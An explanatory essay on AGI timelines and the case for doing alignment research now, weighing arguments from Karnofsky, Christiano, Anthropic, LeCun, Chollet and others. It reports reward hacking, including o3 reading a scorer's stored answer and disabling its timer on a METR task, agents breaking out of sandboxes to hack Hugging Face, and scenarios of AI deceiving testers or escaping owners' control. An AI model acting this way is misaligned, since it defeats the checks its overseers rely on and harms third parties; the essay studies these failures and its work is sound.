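# How close artificial general intelligence is, and whether alignment research can usefully be done now

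## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, and to keep them doing so once they are more capable than the people who check them. Whether this research can be useful now depends partly on how soon AGI will come, and serious forecasts range from next year to next century. It also depends on whether the systems available for study are similar enough to AGI, and on whether an hour of research is more useful today than it will be later. Debates tend to focus on dates and neglect these other two questions.

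### What alignment is

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intended. It reports that in practice researchers work almost entirely on behaviour, because nobody can yet say what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have. OpenAI encountered an alignment failure when it used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Human players understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a well-run race. Instead, as DeepMind (2020) recounts, the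 boat went in circles, hitting the same green blocks over and over.

Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores highly on the measure used to grade it but that the developers or users did not intend.

Ignorance might explain the boat's failure, since it had no notion of what a race was, but it does not explain some more recent cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer, to check o3's against. The code that o3 wrote searched the running scorer for that stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the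 step that let the scorer measure the running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably judged that its shortcuts were fine. Plainer instructions did not help much. On one task, METR told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs.

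*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "intended" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that people find it easy to reconstruct an intention after the fact. To address this, it proposes setting the target beforehand.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a weaker sense of alignment, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In this sense, ordinary product development is already alignment research, and nobody needs an argument for doing it now. The dispute is about the stronger sense, which includes systems that people can no longer check for themselves.

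### Which machine, and which event

The question "When will AGI arrive?" has no single answer because forecasters have different machines in mind. The clearest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others were asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labor". The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although the two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

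Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. One possibility they raise is that the second group thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering. Another is that respondents took full automation to require that employers adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the question that way, although respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Since a research team at RAND read the question that way, some respondents probably did too.

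People who agree on what AGI is may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds other events, including a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change how things go. That date is arguably the one that matters for alignment, and it is the hardest to observe.

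A precise definition of AGI is not necessarily a useful one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the four-part definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotic skills that an AI could lack while doing most remote jobs. It doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

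The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats "AGI" as a loose label for a set of milestones, each defined separately. Three of these milestones recur throughout the debate, and the table lists them with AGI and HLMI in the order in which they would normally arrive.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Standard of comparison |
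|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the programming at a leading AI company | The company's own software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All the AI research there, including the choice of experiments | The best human researchers, working without AI |
| AGI | Most or all cognitive work | People generally, with no agreed test |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts in each field |
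| HLMI | Every task, manual work included, at lower cost | Human workers |

The two earliest milestones each have a rough practical test. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

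By definition, AC arrives no later than SAR, because the AI Futures Model requires a SAR to qualify as an AC and also to match the top human researcher in "research taste", the ability to pick good directions, select experiments and learn from them. SAR is expected to precede TED-AI, but the definitions don't guarantee it. A company with a SAR can set it to work on better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the same sequence, with AI research first and every other field soon after. The gap could still be long. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations the step from SAR to superintelligence takes months, and in others progress stalls until the company has more computing power.

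TED-AI also has a numerical test, which is whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. HLMI comes last in the table because it adds a condition on cost and includes manual work. For example, an AI that knows more about wiring than any electrician may still be unable to wire a house. But HLMI is measured against human workers, while TED-AI has to match top experts, so HLMI could in principle arrive first. AGI's place in the order is the least fixed, because "most or all" allows it to arrive well before TED-AI or at the same time.

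These differences affect how soon alignment research must be ready. Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a SAR in 2027, think the great danger begins when a company lets a misaligned SAR design its successors. On their account, the research must be ready before AGI in the everyday sense exists.

### What a median hides

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. People usually report it as a single year, the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median often differs from the mode, which is the most likely single year. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026.

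| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 74% |
| 2037–2046 | 12% | 86% |
| After 2046, or never | 14% | |

The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2031, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape because the event cannot come earlier than now but could be decades away. Quoting only the most likely year is misleading, because this forecaster gives about a one in four chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2028. The median alone omits the one in ten chance of arrival within twelve months and the one in seven chance of a wait of more than twenty years.

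Some press coverage has confused the most likely year (the mode) with the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their most likely year, but their medians were later. When the group released new forecasts some months afterwards, several newspapers compared the old mode with figures based on medians and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians and shows that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. This delay was shorter than the articles suggested, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

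### The argument in four steps

The case for doing alignment research today, stripped down, goes like this:

1. AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within a working life.
2. The systems that researchers can study now resemble AGI enough for results to carry over.
3. Work done now is worth at least as much as the same effort later.
4. So alignment research is worth doing now.

It takes for granted that misaligned AGI would do serious harm. Without that, none of the steps would interest anyone.

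Step 1 is a weaker claim than the dispute over timelines suggests. A forty-year career that begins in 2026 ends in 2066. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving falls about halfway through that career. The 50% date for full automation of labour falls half a century after the career ends, although the same forecast gave that milestone a 10% chance by 2037. A sceptic and a believer could therefore both cite the survey, and whether step 1 holds depends on which definition they use and how large a chance they count as substantial.

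Step 4 does not follow from step 1 alone. If AGI arrives in 2045 and works on principles nobody has yet thought of, a researcher who spends the next ten years learning how to stop language models from gaming their tests may have little to offer the people who build it. Step 1 would then hold, but step 2 would fail and the work would be mostly wasted. If AGI is instead developed directly from today's models, but better tools in 2035 let one person do in a week what now takes a year, steps 1 and 2 would both hold, and the sensible course might still be to save the money, learn the skills and wait.

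There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because step 3 only compares the value of research at two dates. If AGI were a few months away, an hour of research today would certainly be worth at least as much as an hour in five years' time, but both might be worth almost nothing. Step 4 follows only if the results also reach the people building the system in time to make a difference.

The four main views differ in which steps of the argument they accept. People who think AGI is near and will be similar to today's systems accept the whole argument. Those who think general AI is distant reject step 1, and some of them also reject step 2, because they expect general systems to work differently from today's. Those who think AGI is too near accept step 1 in its strongest form but reject step 4 as it stands, because they expect that unless development slows down, the research won't be finished when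 companies need it. Those who would leave most of the work to AI accept steps 1 and 2 but reject step 3, because they expect an hour of alignment research to achieve far more once AI systems can do it.

A tradeoff underlies these disagreements. As AGI gets nearer, researchers have better systems to study but less time to study them. For instance, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after the reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length. The later model in each pair gamed its specifications more often, by between 32% and 170%. Researchers could not have run this experiment on an agent that steers a boat in a video game. They could run it because companies had built reasoning models, which forecasters also cite as one reason to expect AGI sooner.

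Present research is therefore most useful if AGI is close enough that today's models resemble it, but far enough away that researchers can finish the work and put the findings to use. No one knows when that period would begin or end. If it ran from 2029 to 2036, the hypothetical forecaster above would put 48% on AGI arriving within it, 26% on AGI arriving too soon for the work to be done, and 26% on AGI arriving so late that today's models may be a poor guide.

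## The case that AGI is near and familiar enough to work on now

People have defended all four steps of the argument for at least ten years. In 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and recognised photographs, its defenders thought AGI might come soon enough, and resemble existing systems enough, to justify starting work. They did not say it was imminent.

### Why a one-in-ten chance was enough

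In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much effort to put into risks from AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing most of the world's 2016 jobs at roughly the cost of human workers, or by doing, unaided, the science behind some other world-changing technology. It would not need every human ability, so it could arrive before AGI.

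Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036, so half of those 20 years have now passed.

Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys, because he suspected that respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were helping to list the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet do. The list did not look especially long, some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had already shown how much one general method could achieve. In a well-known image-recognition contest,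 the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky thought that a few more advances as general as deep learning, perhaps one to three, might be enough.

A modest probability was enough for Karnofsky because he was comparing expected values. Suppose a project helps only if transformative AI arrives within the 20 years. Its expected value is p × q × V, where p is the chance of arrival, q is the chance that the project then makes a difference, and V is the good it would then do. If p is 10%, V has to be ten times as large to match a rival project that is certain to be relevant and just as likely to work. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged that the stakes more than made up for the low probability. Raising p to 50% would make the project five times as valuable, but he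 already thought the case strong enough at 10%. People can therefore disagree widely about dates and still agree that the work should start. Karnofsky also regarded 20 years as a short time, since grants that build up a research field often take very long to produce results.

If V is large enough, an argument of this form would justify the work even when p is absurdly small, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky had himself made this objection to earlier arguments about AI. He answered that his 10% came from an investigation that would have produced a lower number if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied. He was also willing to give other technologies low probabilities, such as at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

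A critic who rejects the argument on probability alone needs a very small p. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) offers one, but for something harder to achieve, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It explicitly excludes superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. Someone could accept its figure and still give Karnofsky's broader event a 10% chance.

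The weaker part of the case was the claim that anyone could do useful work so early. Karnofsky wrote that this had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that transformative AI would rest on methods so different from current ones that technical work done now would probably be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because that objection has less force if AI arrives within 20 years, which is also the case with the highest stakes. After conversations about specific technical problems, he also came to believe that some work was worth doing however long AI took. Even if the research failed, he thought, it would train people who could do better work later. He still thought the effort might be futile, and he worried that he and his advisers were in an echo chamber. To check, he approached 35 AI researchers outside his circle and spoke to 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected,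 though a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued later in 2016 that q was higher than it looked. He asked what would follow if researchers could build AGI by giving known learning methods far more computing power and a lot of tuning, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI" and put its probability above 10%. Prosaic alignment is research that prepares for this case.

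Christiano then argued that nobody would know how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning can train a system to score highly on a reward that a computer can easily calculate, but a computer can't easily calculate whether a system is doing what the shareholders would want. He imagined a reinforcement learner running an automated company for profit. While the company is weak, its owners and the law can restrain it, and the owners benefit from the profits. If it becomes better than any human organisation at making products, influencing governments and manipulating people, they may lose control of it. Developers could agree to use only deliberately restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage over those who kept it.

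He then argued that the alignment problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be later. If AGI is prosaic, then by definition it can be built without discovering anything deeply surprising about intelligence. Researchers with the finished system in front of them might work several times faster, but they would not suddenly go from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

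Christiano answered the objection that too many details were still unknown with a short calculation. Suppose that AGI could have any of several designs, that each would need a completely different alignment method, and that the most likely design has a 40% chance. A researcher who works on that design today has a 40% chance of working on the right one, while one who waits until the design is known is certain to. Waiting therefore raises the expected value of an hour's work by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. In general, knowing the design multiplies the expected value by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. This is an average, and in 60% of cases the early work in the example would be wasted. The calculation also assumes that the true design is on the list, which follows if AGI is prosaic, but a sceptic about today's methods would deny that.

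Christiano thought prosaic AGI should get more attention than its probability alone would suggest. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is about ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Early arrival also makes prosaic AGI more likely, since there is less time to invent something else. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and AGI is prosaic in 40% of early cases and 5% of late ones. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 12%, but if early cases count ten times as much, it accounts for 30% of the total importance.

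He considered several other objections:

- AGI might not be prosaic. Christiano replied that it would probably still use many of the same techniques, and so share some of the same problems.
- Alignment might turn out to be easy. In that case, he said, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now and move on.
- Aligning prosaic AGI might be impossible, as some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed. Christiano thought nobody had an argument strong enough to justify confidence in that, because it would have to rule out every possible method. If it were true, the world would need to know early, because safety would then depend on countries and companies agreeing to hold back.

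The reply about easy alignment overlooks that a problem could be easy for someone who has a capable model to experiment on and very hard for someone who does not. Christiano's claim that waiting adds little is the most doubtful part of his case, and others who favour early work have since argued nearly the opposite.

His description of the danger has held up better. The way o3 cheated on METR's programming task is what he expected of reinforcement learners.

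### Turning worries into experiments

A few months before he made this argument, Christiano, Karnofsky's three advisers and two other researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems that people could start on at once. They thought that talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents involving an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Their five problems were side effects, reward hacking, oversight that is too demanding to give often, dangerous exploration, and conditions unlike those in training. Agreement between these early texts is weak evidence, since much of it comes from the same few people.

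The problem of side effects is a small version of an old fear, that a powerful machine with a narrow goal would wreck everything the goal leaves out. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase that is in the way. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage. A more general idea is to penalise any change to the room, measured by how far the room is from its starting state. But that penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything.

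Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stayed passive. Even staying passive is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it. To test such ideas, they proposed a simple simulation in which an agent has to move a block past a set of vases. The agent isn't told to avoid the vases, and their arrangement changes every time so that it can't memorise a route. An effective penalty should teach it to avoid them anyway, and should eventually work on tasks it has never seen.

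Amodei and colleagues' oversight problem starts from a similar fear, that people will be unable to check the work of very capable systems. In the office, the only obstacle is that a thorough inspection takes hours, so the owner cannot do one after every clean. They proposed an experiment in which an agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes but has to do well in all of them. In the office, such an agent could learn that some quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, usually predict the result of the full inspection. It should also learn not to hide dirt under the rug, because that would make the check misleading. They suggested starting with balancing a simulated pole on a cart and then moving on to Atari games. The agent succeeds if it learns nearly as fast as one that always sees its reward.

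Anyone with a computer could run these experiments and find out whether a method had failed. Most earlier writing on the subject offered no such test. But the experiments leave out part of the original fear. In the oversight experiment, the rare inspection is always correct, whereas an inspection of a system more capable than its inspectors might be wrong.

Taylor (2016), writing for MIRI, proposed testing whether such work would last by asking if a solution would still apply to systems much more capable than today's. A solution fails if it depends on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. Some of the proposals in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* do badly on this test. One was to plant deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" and stop any agent that exploits them, although the paper acknowledged that a capable agent might recognise the trap. The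 paper's proposal to train a second model on a small number of judgements, so that it could predict the rest, has lasted better. It is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate some of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model on those predictions.

### Anthropic's argument for studying the most capable models

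Large language models had changed the case by 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. The company, which Amodei leads, based this estimate mainly on growth in the computing power used for training. OpenAI had used about 250 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further increase of about 1,000 times within five years. Many of its staff felt that such a large increase could bring human-level performance on most tasks, though the company acknowledged that this judgment was based on intuition.

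Anthropic also argued that researchers need the most capable, or "frontier", models for some safety work. Its main reason was that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, where a model might be able to deceive the people testing it. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, so they need to argue well. Researchers also have to learn how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them would produce convincing evidence of it.

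This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once AGI existed. If Anthropic is right, much alignment research could not have begun in 2016, no matter how many people wanted to do it.

The obvious objection is that this argument gives a company a reason to build the systems it fears. Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off but replied that vital research would slow dramatically if cautious researchers worked only on models far behind the frontier. It said that it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, and that it had used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before releasing it. It also planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

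Matuschak found this unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's essay. He pointed out that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to speed up. He added that it had not explained why other companies would take notice of its safety research.

Anthropic's reply shows that safety researchers need access to capable models, but it does much less to show that their employer has to compete in building them. Some of the research needs neither, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied specification gaming in models that anyone could download. Anthropic answered that deeper work, such as examining a model's internal workings or retraining it, requires more than the ordinary access that customers buy. That is as much a reason for existing companies to give outside researchers deeper access as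 it is to found another company.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants safety-minded companies to build a lead over their rivals if a global pause proves impossible, then stop and use that lead to do alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a leading company could instead stop its capability research first, move staff to alignment, and resume training if no one followed. Irving's plan would let researchers study the company's existing frontier models without requiring it to build the next one.

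### Three ways that nearness could help

These writers agree that nearer AGI makes present research more useful, but they have different reasons, and the reasons lead to different predictions.

Christiano's reason for working on alignment now is that researchers may already know the basic design of AGI. If knowing the design is what matters, an alignment method that works on today's models should also work on their successors with modest changes, as long as companies keep that design. Whether the work is done early or late in that period should make little difference. When companies switch to a different design, much of the work should lose its value at once.

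Anthropic's reason is that researchers can produce a failure and measure it. If that is right, progress should be uneven. Work on deception, for example, should go slowly until some model can deceive its testers, and then speed up because researchers can try a remedy and see whether it works. This applies only to failures that researchers can observe. Anthropic warned that in the worst case everything might look fine until very powerful systems existed, and that studying better models would then give researchers false confidence.

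If AGI is near, less alignment research may also become obsolete, because AI systems will be redesigned fewer times before the research is used. Even a narrow result, such as a tool that detects lies in one family of models, might be very useful if it comes two generations before AGI, but useless if it comes ten generations before. General ideas should last longer. RLHF is some evidence of this, because researchers were already discussing its basic idea when AI systems played Atari games, and Anthropic credits RLHF with making its later safety methods possible.

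These advantages need not arrive together. In 2016 Christiano could plausibly claim to know the design, but nobody could yet observe the failures that worried him most in any system. Research on today's models could also be out of date when AGI arrives, even if that happens very soon. If AI systems take over AI research, they might go through ten redesigns in a year.

### Where the authors stand in 2026

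These writers have become more worried that time is short. Karnofsky began as a sceptic, according to Podchaser, but in 2023 he narrowed his work to making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the models of the time posed no imminent concern, but in June 2026 it warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that the company called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing, since Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Matuschak's complaint about incentives applies here too, although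 a real pause would presumably cost the company a good deal.

Christiano, who went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that better grading and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies go ahead as fast as they can, and that he wants them to pause work on better algorithms. In 2016 he argued that researchers could start work on alignment before AGI existed,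 and he now hopes that AI systems will work out the rest of the solution.

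## The case that general AI is distant or will change things slowly

Some sceptics think that AI still lacks ideas that any generally intelligent machine will need, and that nobody can align a system before its design exists. Others expect AI to keep improving, perhaps quickly, but think that people and organisations will need decades to rearrange their work around it. These views are distinct, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away might still expect it to change everything within a month of arriving. They also lead to different advice about alignment.

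### The missing ideas

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an early 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. By that December he had replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). He pointed out that almost all of deep learning's value still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people.

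The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is persuasive partly because overpopulation happens slowly. A colony would take generations to fill the planet, and its leaders could watch the population grow. For AI to be similar, a long interval would have to separate the first general systems from the first dangerous ones. Ng's point about supervised learning suggests only that the first general systems were some way off, not how long that interval would be.

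Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made a different objection while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In remarks that TechSpot reported in 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In 2024 he used a version set in 1925, about jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. This objection would hold even if human-level AI were only five years away, because engineers make a machine safe largely by finding out how that machine fails. Madhyamam quoted him as saying that researchers lacked "essential concepts", which would take "years if not decades" to arrive.

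The history of the jet partly supports him. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but no such engine ran until 1937. Engineers already knew some things that would apply to any aircraft, such as that metal weakens under repeated loads, which earlier engineers had studied in railway axles. But that knowledge wasn't enough to prevent two Comets, the first jet airliners, from breaking up in the air in 1954, after repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked their fuselages. Investigators worked out the details by testing a whole fuselage in a water tank.

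LeCun mainly objects to step 2 of the argument, that results from today's systems will carry over. He also thinks that the true design isn't yet on researchers' list, which undermines Christiano's calculation about the value of waiting, because that calculation assumed it was.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to look for the missing concepts. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he considers large language models a dead end. He expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models", systems that learn physical laws and causes and can predict the effects of actions. He explained why in Seoul in October 2026, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A language model learns to predict the next word. LeCun agrees that this works very well for programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable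 sequences, but he said most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, also thinks language models are not enough, but his argument is about learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A high test score can be misleading, because with enough training data developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. He therefore designed a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle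 has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. Language models did badly at ARC for years, and Chollet concluded that they mostly recombined stored patterns. He also complained that the industry's enthusiasm for them drew money and talent away from other ideas. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a set of examples.

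LeCun and Chollet's view that current AI is missing something does not imply that AGI is far away. Both have founded companies to find what is missing, and someone could find it next year. Their view gives more reason to doubt that current alignment research will apply to AGI than to doubt that AGI will arrive within a working lifetime.

This view implies that researchers should wait until someone has a design for human-level AI before working on its alignment, and secure existing systems in the meantime. LeCun has written that alignment will be manageable, but that any claim about it is speculation without a design. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, he called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents did exactly what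 their developers had asked, and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them.

Better sandboxes would have helped by limiting the damage. But an agent that follows the letter of its task and breaks into another company's computers has still not done what its developers intended, and alignment researchers study that problem. LeCun could still reply that we can learn little from language models about how a system built around a world model would fail. Safety work on such a system might resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can test each component separately but need a huge amount of further testing to learn how the components interact on real roads.

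### What the 2025 AAAI survey asked

Many academic researchers share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 experienced researchers, AAAI (2025). About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

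Fortune (2025) treated this result as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". But the survey question covered all "current AI approaches", so a respondent who distrusted language models but trusted another existing method should not have answered "unlikely". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, reporting that hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. But a researcher could consider scaling necessary and still doubt that it would be enough. The 76% is also not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone who thought AGI needed one more idea and expected it within a year would have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait a century.

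It is also unclear how many people the 76% is based on, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the figure comes from about 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the other respondents.

AAAI's members had doubts about scaling, but 72% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety wanted technical research on safety. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points to another result, that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

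The report's chapter on safety calls current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and questions whether any is the right way to proceed. That could be a reason to wait or to do more basic science. For basic science, AAAI suggests combining machine learning with formal reasoning, in which every conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the premises. One open question in the report is how to prove that an embodied agent will almost always reach its goals without violating safety constraints. Work on this would not depend on language models, so it would suit someone who thinks essential ideas are missing but doesn't want to wait for them.

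### Russell's reply, and how far it goes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed to the AAAI report and shares some of its doubts. He told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the systems, had always seemed misplaced to him. He still thinks work on controlling AGI should start early.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because companies are already spending heavily to build AGI. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would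 breathe there.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer to the claim that the danger is too far away to bother with. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, because engineers already know what an asteroid is and can practise deflecting one. A hypothetical timetable shows the difficulty of preparing before the design of AGI is known. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2046, that someone will discover its design in 2041, and that alignment work specific to the design takes eight years. Researchers would then finish in 2049, three years late, however early they started on everything else. Work done in 2026 would help only if it shortened those eight years. If it cut them to four, researchers would finish in 2045, a year before AGI arrived.

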